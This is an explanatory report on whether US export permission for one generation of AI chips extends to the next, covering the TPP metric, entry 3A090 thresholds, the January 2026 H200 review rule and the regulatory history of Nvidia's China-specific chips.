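# Whether export permission for one generation of AI chips carries over to the next

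## How the United States restricts AI chips by performance

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and many other countries. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, releases a new generation every year or two. Its Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and H20) were followed by Blackwell (the B200 and B300), and Rubin is next. American officials define the restricted chips mainly by measured performance. Since January 2026, they have also been willing to consider licenses to sell chips about as powerful as the H200 to China. When a company releases a faster chip, someone has to decide whether the permission extends to it or the process starts again.

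### Who decides, and what a license is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS lists these items on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips fall under entry 3A090. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from Congress's audit office, BIS's stated reason for including them is that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage.

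BIS does not act alone. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review license applications, according to GAO, and a disagreement among them can climb through a series of interagency bodies as far as the President. BIS has 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it upward. Even the drafting of rules can happen elsewhere. In November 2026 BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

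A license requirement means that an exporter needs government approval before shipping a given item to a given place or customer, but it does not ban the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm summary, sets out where the requirement for AI chips now applies. It covers three groups of countries, one of which is the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, though shipments to qualifying American-owned companies there are exempt. The requirement depends on the customer as well as the destination, so an exporter also needs a license to supply a company headquartered in China, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates.

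How BIS handles a license application depends on the review policy attached to the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, the expected answer is no, but BIS officials told GAO that an applicant can still overcome the presumption with enough justification and evidence. The CSIS analysis *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* likewise says that the "prohibition" on selling advanced memory chips to China is really a license requirement with a presumption of denial. According to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach*, a House committee wanted the term to mean that a license for a blacklisted company "will be denied in essentially every instance", because it thought too many such applications were succeeding.

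Under case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security no longer expects to refuse an application, but it doesn't promise approval. Its general review procedures require it to examine the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. An official said of a similar change for rockets, "It's not an automatic approval" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says*, 2025).

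The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved H200-class chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. In the rule's paperwork estimates, the bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Two chips can therefore require the same license but have very different chances of approval.

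### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the technical notes to entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

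MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models' computation consists mostly of these operations. MacTOPS is doubled because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "TOPS" or "TFLOPS" figure on the data sheet.

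Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied, or in the longer one if they differ. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply them faster. Multiplying speed by bit length offsets this, so a chip does not score higher merely for working with shorter numbers. In an example from BIS, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

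The notes settle most questions about which data-sheet figures count. Many chips can skip some of the zeros in a sparse matrix (a grid of numbers in which many entries are zero), and makers advertise the doubled speed that results. BIS counts only the dense figure, which is the speed without skipping. If a chip has different TPPs at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity for the H200. The dense figure is half of that, 989.5, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. The MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, performs about 2,615 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of roughly 20,920. That is just under the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. BIS names the MI325X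 as an example of a chip that qualifies, so it very likely chose the limit with that chip in mind.

Because TPP is a number, officials can also add it up across a data center. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule applies to data centers that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That total equals the TPP of about 758 H200s.

### What TPP leaves out

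TPP measures only the theoretical peak performance of a single chip. BIS has separate measures for how small the chip is, how quickly data reaches it, and how well it works alongside thousands of others.

*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Without a limit on it, a company could sell many small chips, each below the TPP limit, that together match a large one. Only logic silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a maker cannot lower the figure by adding cheap older silicon to the package. The H200's main die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

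*Total DRAM bandwidth* is the rate, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), at which the chip exchanges data with its memory chips, whether these are in the same package or outside it. Low bandwidth can leave a fast processor waiting for data, especially when a finished model is generating text. The chip then has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can generate text. A chip can have high memory bandwidth even if its TPP is low. For example, the H20, which Nvidia built for China, has about 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth.

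*Interconnect bandwidth* is the total rate at which data can pass into and out of a chip through all its inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. It indicates how well the chip will work in a large cluster, which is how companies train big models. The original October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was based partly on this figure. A year later, BIS replaced that version of the entry with simpler paragraphs and dropped interconnect speed from the test. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the change as a response to both security aims and industry comments. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant must report the figure to BIS and an independent laboratory must confirm it, but there is no upper limit on it.

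### The thresholds in entry 3A090

The entry sorts chips into two bands, using only TPP and performance density.

- **3A090.a**, the more powerful band, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

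Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside both bands if their TPP is below 4,800.

These figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text. The November 2026 rule changed many of the surrounding provisions, including the list of countries. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes none to the performance thresholds.

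The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just short of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just short of 3.2, so neither part of 3A090.b covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD have calibrated chips for China to fall just below the thresholds while remaining useful for AI. The government can also require a license for a chip below the thresholds, as it did in 2025 when it told Nvidia to apply for one for the H20.

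The thresholds in 3A090 determine whether a chip needs a license. The January 2026 rule sets separate limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, which determine how BIS will review an application to send the chip to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm summary, puts those limits at roughly the level of the H200 and the MI325X. An H200 therefore needs a license but qualifies for the more lenient review.

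### The chips compared

Published TPP figures for the newer chips conflict because some writers use sparse speeds and others leave out 4-bit speeds for chips that support them. The table below calculates TPP from the makers' advertised dense speeds and uses the highest result across all bit lengths, as the notes to 3A090 require.

| Chip | Maker and generation | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
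|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia Hopper | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | Nvidia Hopper | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | AMD CDNA 3 | 1,307 | about 20,920 | 6,000 |
| B30A | Nvidia Blackwell | about 1,125 | about 27,000 | about 4,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia Blackwell | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |
| B300 | Nvidia Blackwell | 2,250 | 54,000 | about 8,000 |
| Rubin | Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | about 140,000 | about 22,000 |

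The B30A row is an estimate, because Nvidia has published no data sheet for this proposed chip for China. Press reports in 2025 described it as half of a B300, so its row halves the B300's numbers. The B200 and B300 rows use Nvidia's figures for its standard eight-chip boards. Nvidia rates the same designs somewhat higher in its liquid-cooled racks, which would give TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000. For Rubin, Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit speed for running models that would put the TPP at 200,000. It is unclear whether that speed should count, because it relies on hardware that compresses data as it runs, and the notes to 3A090 deal only with sparse and dense figures.

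The table includes a 16-bit column because TPP and 16-bit speed no longer rise together. On Hopper chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so TPP is the same at 16 bits as at 8. Nvidia has since devoted more and more of its circuitry to short numbers. The B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200, but its dense 4-bit speed is 13,500 trillion operations per second, up from 9,000. Multiplied by the bit length of four, that raises TPP by 50%, from 36,000 to 54,000. Rubin has about 1.8 times the 16-bit speed of a B200 and nearly four times the TPP.

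How much the extra TPP helps depends on the work. Developers benefit because they run many trained models at 4 bits and do a growing share of training at 8 bits. Scientific simulations that use higher precision gain little.

The B30A has a lower estimated 16-bit speed than the MI325X, and its memory bandwidth is well within the January 2026 limit. Its TPP would be about 18,000 if counted at 16 bits, but its 4-bit arithmetic raises it to about 27,000, which exceeds the limit of 21,000. A successor chip can therefore exceed a limit that an older chip satisfies, even if the older chip is faster for some purposes.

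A chipmaker cannot tell from a new chip's measured performance alone whether it may export the chip, because restrictions and permissions are separate. The restriction determines whether the maker needs a license. The permission may be a lenient review policy for a class of chips, or a license already issued for one of them. Either form of permission might automatically cover the next chip, or it might cover only the chips that existed when officials wrote it.

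## What the rules do with a chip that did not exist when they were written

American restrictions on AI chips usually cover new chips automatically, while American permissions usually do not. BIS defines most restrictions by performance, so a faster chip falls under them as soon as it exists, but a license covers the products that the exporter listed in its application. The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips is harder to classify because BIS defined that permission by performance too, but attached conditions that depend on how many of the chips Americans have already bought.

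### How a restriction covers the next chip

The clearest early example of a license requirement that covered future chips is a letter the government sent Nvidia on August 26, 2022, before entry 3A090 existed. The letter required a license to send China or Russia the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, or the H100, which was still in development. It also covered "any future NVIDIA integrated circuit" that roughly matched or beat the A100 on both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The requirement extended to systems containing such chips and to technology for developing or supporting them. Nvidia described the letter in a securities filing, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes at length. Nvidia warned that about $400 million of expected sales to China might be affected.

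Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) identifies this as an "is informed" letter, a notice that lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company without changing the published rules. Because the letter included a clause on future chips, BIS did not have to send a new letter each time Nvidia designed a faster chip. The clause covered only chips that reached both levels, so a chip as fast as the A100 but with slower links would have fallen outside it.

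The government soon gave Nvidia some permissions as well, but limited them to named chips, purposes and dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. For instance, Nvidia could keep supporting American customers of the A100 until March 2023, but that permission would not have covered a later chip.

Entry 3A090 now applies the performance approach to every company. Rubin far exceeds the entry's thresholds, so Nvidia needs a license to send it to China even though no official has made a decision about Rubin.

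This asymmetry is easy to defend. If officials leave a chip out of a restriction, its maker may ship thousands before they can react, whereas an exporter whose chip is missing from a license only has to apply again and wait.

### What a license covers

Under *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, which contains BIS's general rules on licenses, a license covers only the items, end uses and parties that the exporter described in its application and any letters of explanation. For physical goods, BIS also sets a quantity and a dollar value. The exporter may not exceed the quantity, but in some circumstances it may exceed the dollar value by up to 10%. Licenses generally last four years.

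Exporters can make some small changes to a license without asking BIS, such as lowering the price or rewording the description of the item. BIS specifically excludes "an actual change in the item to be shipped" from these changes, and exporters must apply for a replacement license to make any change that BIS doesn't list. A company with a license for 10,000 H200s therefore cannot use it to ship 10,000 of the H200's successor, or even 9,000 H200s and 1,000 successors.

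The company could also lose the license it has, because BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. BIS can even order the return of a shipment already on its way.

A license can still cover a future chip if the application described the chip and BIS agreed. Cerebras, an American company that builds AI computers around unusually large processors, appears to have obtained such a license. An earlier company filing, summarized in Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, mentioned a license to sell its CS-2 system in the United Arab Emirates. In its 2026 prospectus, Cerebras said it had licenses for "our CS-2, CS-3, and future CS-4 systems". The buyers are G42, an Emirati technology company, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

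So BIS can approve a successor before it goes on sale, but the example is a limited precedent for China. The Emirates are not under a US arms embargo, and BIS does not start from a presumption of denial there. The licenses also came with strict security conditions. Cerebras warned that BIS could revoke them if the company or its customers broke those conditions, even after the systems had been built. The CS-4 license lets Cerebras plan ahead, but the company might still build machines that it can no longer deliver.

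### The January 2026 test, step by step

A review policy is broader than a license because it applies to every application of a certain type. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule provides case-by-case review for applications to export to China and Macau that meet the following conditions.

1. **Performance.** The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that exceeds either limit does not qualify.
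2. **Route.** The exporter must ship from the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, so the exporter first has to import them. If it ships directly from Taiwan to China, the presumption of denial remains.
3. **Location of the buyer.** The end user must be in China or Macau. A Chinese company's data center in Singapore does not qualify.
4. **American sales.** The applicant must report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also report the chip's main specifications and explain any changes to them since launch.
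5. **American supply.** The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, and that they will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
6. **The 50 percent cap.** The computing power exported to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may be at most half of what American customers have received in "the same advanced computing commodities".
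7. **Customer checks.** The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no blacklisted party will use them, including over the internet. It must also describe the buyer's customer screening and physical security, and list remote users from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, further conditions apply to the models that its customers train.
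8. **Outside testing.** An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. It has to confirm that the chips perform no better than the application stated, which makes it hard to slip a faster successor into a shipment licensed for an older chip.

An applicant may promise to provide the certification later, as long as BIS has it before the chips leave. If the application includes neither the certification nor that promise, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

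The supply condition may be the hardest to meet. The H200 uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the better Blackwell chips, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Even before the rule, the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes both, had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that sales to China do not reduce American supply. The problem would be worst for a brand-new chip, since buyers usually compete hardest for new chips in the first months.

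Exporters can use the test to work out how BIS will begin its review, but not what it will decide. An exporter that meets every condition gets a case-by-case review, and BIS can still refuse the license. The administration can also approve chips above the limits or change the rule at any time, which is why CNAS calls the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint".

The import step in the second condition has a price. The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump announced a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that are not for use in the United States. As Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out, the tariff applies to chips in two narrow bands:

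- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 falls in the first tariff band and the MI325X in the second. CNAS found that no other chip both falls in a band and qualifies under the export rule. The tariff therefore fits these two existing chips much more closely than the export limits do. A later chip could easily meet the export limits but fall outside both bands, and the government would then collect nothing on it.

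### A date that appears only in the summary

Parts of the January rule differ on whether BIS would review a newly launched chip case by case if the chip is under both performance limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, published in the Federal Register, opens with a summary that precedes the amendments to the regulations. The summary limits the policy to chips already on commercial sale in the United States "at the time of publication of this rule". Under that wording, a chip launched in February 2026 or later does not qualify, however weak it is.

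The amendments contain no such date. The main one, section 742.6(b)(10)(iii), provides for case-by-case review of "commodities" below the two limits if the applicant supplies the information listed in paragraph (dd) of supplement no. 2 to part 748. That information includes how many units the applicant has shipped to American customers "at the time of the license application". Paragraph (dd) does not require the applicant to certify that the chip was on sale in January 2026, or set a minimum number of American sales. The explanation between the summary and the amendments mentions "commercially available" chips but gives no date.

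Law firms that summarized the rule for clients described this condition in different ways:

| Reading | Who describes it this way |
|---|---|
| On sale in the United States by mid-January 2026 | Morgan Lewis; Mortlock and colleagues; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| On sale in the United States, with no date given | Covington; Pillsbury; Baker McKenzie |
| No mention of American availability as a separate condition | ArentFox Schiff |

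Morgan Lewis reads the rule most strictly, concluding that "only models already on the US market" qualify, and not designs made solely for export. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, also require a chip to have been on sale, but as of January 13, when BIS released the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* uses January 15, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The two-day difference hardly matters, but it suggests that the regulation itself doesn't specify a date.

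Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a looser condition, under which applicants must certify that the chips "are commercially available within the United States" and report the number shipped by the time they apply. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* likewise describes an availability requirement without a date, and Baker McKenzie uses the phrase "commercially available" without defining it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists only the performance limits and the certifications. These are short client notes, and the firms may not have been taking a position on future chips, so it would be a mistake to treat the notes as evidence of one.

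BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), does not help much either. It lists the H200, the MI325X "and similar chips" as covered by the policy, but does not mention when they went on sale. It also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That could support covering new chips under the policy, but it could equally mean that BIS expects to write new rules for them.

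The undated reading has the better legal argument. American courts generally give the text of a regulation priority over its preamble, though they may consult the preamble when the text is unclear. The text here isn't obviously unclear. It lists what an applicant must provide, and the January date is not on the list. The best argument for the dated reading is that BIS deliberately put the date in the most prominent part of the document, and it's hard to see what else the phrase could mean.

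An exporter would still be unwise to rely on winning this argument. Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from the usual form of court review, so in practice BIS will decide what its own rule means. Even if BIS accepted the undated reading, it could review the application case by case and refuse it because the chip is too new.

If the January date applies, the list of eligible chips can only shrink, as makers stop producing older ones, until BIS writes another rule. A new chip could be cheaper and slower than an H200 and still face a presumption of denial. If the date does not apply, any new chip below the fixed performance limits can join the list once it has American customers.

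### How the 50 percent cap treats a new chip

Even on the more generous reading, a new chip has to comply with the cap, which depends on sales history, and a new chip has hardly any.

To apply the cap, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the units it has shipped to American customers, from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. It may export up to half of that total to China and Macau. If American customers have received 100,000 units of a chip, the limit is 50,000 units, whatever the chip's TPP, because every unit has the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to shipments of the product, while the regulation refers to TPP, but the two measures give the same limit for a single chip model. Morgan Lewis says that exporters may use either.

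Two consequences follow from this arithmetic. Both are inferences from the rules' wording, since BIS does not appear to have published guidance that confirms or rejects them. Its May 31, 2026 guidance dealt with where buyers have their headquarters (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as addressing remote access and the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

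A new chip starts with almost no allowance. Suppose a company ships 10,000 units a month to American customers. After one month it could export 5,000 units to China, and after a year 60,000. Applying early limits how much the company can export, because the count stops on the application date and the license covers a fixed quantity. To export more, the company has to apply again with a new count.

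The cap allows much larger exports of older chips. By January 2026 the H200 had been in commercial use for more than a year and a half, and American buyers had largely moved on to Blackwell, according to CNAS. The H200's total American sales had nearly stopped growing, so its allowance was already close to its maximum. The cap therefore implicitly delays exports, because a chip becomes available to China in large numbers only after Americans have bought it in large numbers, by which time they may prefer something newer.

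**A China-only variant has no allowance**, because the allowance is half the number of units sold in the United States, and none have been sold there. The maker could try to create an allowance by selling the variant at home, but it would need American buyers for two chips for every one it wanted to send to China.

Both consequences depend on BIS counting each chip model separately. The regulation compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", and the explanation refers to shipments "of that product". Covington takes this to mean "identical" chips, and CNAS also applies the cap to each chip. ArentFox Schiff leaves out the word "same" and compares the chips for export with AI chips shipped to American customers. If BIS pooled all of a company's chips, Nvidia could use its large American sales of Blackwell to justify exports of a brand-new chip, or of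 one made only for China. The word "same" would then have no effect, which is a good reason to doubt this reading.

It's less clear how much a chip can change before it counts as a new product. For the cap, BIS identifies a chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power consumption. This suggests that changing any of these creates a new product with a sales count of zero. Yet BIS also asks applicants to explain changes to the specifications "for this model since launched", which suggests that a model can change and remain the same model. An H200 with slightly more memory might therefore keep the H200's sales history. The maker of a China-only variant could make the same argument by presenting its chip as a slower H200. BIS could accept that, but deliberately weakening a chip for one country is very different from making a routine revision.

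It is also unclear whether the cap applies to each license separately or to all exports together. Covington describes it as a limit on chips exported "under the license", which would let a company use its whole allowance under one license and then apply for another of the same size. CNAS describes a limit on total shipments to China, which fits the regulation better, because the regulation refers to the aggregate exported and does not mention individual licenses. Covington's reading would help the maker of a new chip, but not the maker of a China-only variant, whose allowance would be zero under every license.

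### Three chips put through the test

This table applies the conditions to one real chip and two invented ones. The invented chips are identical except that only one has American customers. Both came out after January 2026 and have a TPP of 18,000 and memory bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s. The table leaves out the supply, customer and testing conditions, which depend more on the exporter and the buyer than on the chip's age.

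| | B200 | Later chip sold in the US | China-only variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000? | No (36,000) | Yes (18,000) | Yes (18,000) |
| Memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s? | No (about 8,000) | Yes (5,000) | Yes (5,000) |
| On US sale in January 2026? | Yes | No | No |
| US shipments at the time of application | Large | 40,000 units | None |
| Most units the cap would allow | Not relevant | 20,000 | 0 |
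| How BIS would start its review | Presumption of denial | Depends on the January date | Presumption of denial |

The B200 exceeds the rule's performance limits, so BIS does not consider that it was on sale in the United States well before the rule, or that its American sales would give it a generous allowance under the cap. Nvidia would have to cut the chip's TPP by about 42% and its memory bandwidth by about 19% to get under the limits. The result would be a different product, with no American sales to earn it an allowance.

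**The later chip sold in the United States** is the case the rule leaves open. It is less powerful than the MI325X, which is eligible, but if the January 2026 date applies, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial. If the date doesn't apply, BIS reviews the application case by case, and the company can seek a license for up to 20,000 units. If its American shipments later reach 80,000, the total limit would rise to 40,000, and the company could apply to export another 20,000.

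At a TPP of 18,000, the chip falls between the two tariff bands, so the company could import it for testing and send it on to China without paying the 25% tariff. That may make approval less likely. In its estimates, CNAS assumed that the administration would license only chips on which it collects the tariff. If that assumption is right, the chip has little chance of approval until the President changes the bands, whatever BIS decides about the date.

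For the **China-only variant**, the result is the same on all but the unlikely readings of the rules. The chip was not on sale in January 2026, it is not commercially available in the United States now, and its allowance under the cap is zero. Its hardware is identical to that of the chip in the previous column.

If the maker weakens the variant further, to the level of the H20, the January policy's cap and other conditions no longer apply. BIS wrote that policy for chips that entry 3A090 restricts, and a chip that weak falls outside the entry. BIS can still require a license by letter, but it then sets the terms for that chip separately. A company designing a chip for China alone is therefore in a better legal position with a very weak chip than with one close to the H200, even though BIS is officially willing to consider licensing sales of the H200 itself to China.

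## How each new chip for China has been treated since 2022

Since 2022, Nvidia has sold China three chips that it weakened to comply with American export limits: the A800, the H800 and the H20. It planned a fourth, the B30A, but the White House rejected it. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened. Officials changed the standard almost every time, and a new generation of chips reached China on the previous generation's terms only once.

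### The A800 and the H800

The first version of entry 3A090 took effect on October 21, 2022, with a presumption of denial for China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The entry covered a chip only if it met both of two conditions, which the Federal Register (2022) prints in full:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at a total rate of 600 GB/s or more.
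- Its TPP, to use BIS's later name for the figure, was 4,800 or more.

The A100 has a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s and a TPP of 4,992. BIS had evidently drawn the line just beneath it.

Nvidia needed to get under only one of the two limits, and it chose the one on link speed. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 GB/s. In a November 2022 Reuters story carried by FX Empire, Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, which was at most about two months after the government's August letter on the A100. It also said the chip met "the U.S. Government's clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

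In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its next-generation H100 for China. *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reports that the company would not say how the two chips differed. A specification sheet later listed the H800's link speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the A800's. BIS had limited computing power only in chips with fast links, so as long as Nvidia kept the links slow, it could give Chinese customers the new generation's full increase in computing power without any official having to make a decision about the H800.

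Nvidia argued that the rule would become more restrictive over time without being changed. In a May 2023 Reuters report (Taipei Times, 2023), the company said it had to make "products with an expanding gap between the two markets". Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap to grow quickly because training demands were doubling every six to 12 months. He was right about link speed, which rose from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on Blackwell, while Chinese versions would have had to stay below 600. But the rule did not widen the gap in computing power.

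The slow links also hurt Chinese buyers less than one would expect from the specifications. Experts told Reuters that the H800 would take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its biggest model from 11 days to four. Naveen Rao, who ran the AI start-up MosaicML, predicted that engineers could get around the slow links with better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek later did much of this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and organized the work so that the chips exchanged less data.

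### The October 2023 rewrite and the H20

BIS revised the entry on October 17, 2023. It kept the figure of 4,800 but dropped link speed, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls "the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips". That change was enough to bring both chips under the entry, although the A800 exceeded 4,800 by only 4 percent.

BIS also added limits on performance density and a lower band of restricted chips, both of which are still in the entry today. Its stated reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that some chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

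BIS took a year to rewrite its controls. It received 43 public comments, according to the Federal Register, and worked on the new parameters with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members. Most of the new rule was to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its data-center chips immediately. By then, the A800 had been available for about a year and the H800 for about seven months.

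TweakTown reported that Nvidia had designed a replacement, the H20, and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, to meet the new limits. Nvidia had planned to launch the H20 on November 16, a day before the rule took effect, but delayed the launch.

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H800's TPP, the main American measure of chip performance. But BIS no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could restore it to the full 900 GB/s. The H20's memory bandwidth, about 4,000 GB/s, is higher than the H100's 3,350 GB/s. Chinese companies therefore lost a great deal of capacity to train large models, but far less capacity to run them.

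On December 2, 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers about designing to a "cut line". If a redesigned chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). Despite Raimondo's warning, the H20 stayed outside the license requirement for another 16 months.

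### April 2025: a letter about bandwidth

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, according to its quarterly results (Nvidia 2025). BIS had not changed the thresholds in entry 3A090, and the H20 was still below them. The government went back to notifying a company directly, as it had in August 2022.

This time the requirement was based on bandwidth. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia says it covers the H20 and any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The H20 has about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House also applied the requirement to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

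Nvidia could no longer cut a chip's TPP further and leave its other specifications unchanged. The wording also does not make clear whether a chip with three-quarters of the H20's memory bandwidth and the same link speed would count as a "combination", and the government has published no formula for deciding this.

Nvidia disclosed at the time that the government was worried about Chinese supercomputers and had said on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, but in practice the ban lasted three months.

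### Fifteen percent of revenue

In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced that the U.S. government had assured it of licenses for the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes this as a quiet reversal. The license requirement remained and the H20 was the same chip as in April, but the state of trade talks had changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

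The government then asked for a share of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said on August 11 that he had wanted 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308.

Officials told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more, but nobody wrote the arrangement into a regulation, perhaps because it would have been hard to defend in court. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for considering a license application.

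The arrangement led to few sales. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on August 27, the company said that some Chinese customers had licenses but it had not shipped them any chips. By then, Beijing was discouraging purchases. The US government never formally ended the arrangement, but the H200 decision overtook it after four months.

### The B30A

Nvidia had meanwhile been working on the B30A, a successor to the H20. According to press reports in August 2025, it would have used the Blackwell design, with one large piece of silicon instead of the B300's two. Its estimated TPP of about 27,000 is more than 11 times the H20's and far above the 4,800 threshold, so Nvidia would have needed a license for each sale. The permission for the H20 did not carry over to the B30A.

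Trump at first seemed willing to negotiate. On August 11 he said he might accept a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Cuts of that size would give the B300 a TPP of about 27,000 to 38,000, and the B30A was at the bottom of that range.

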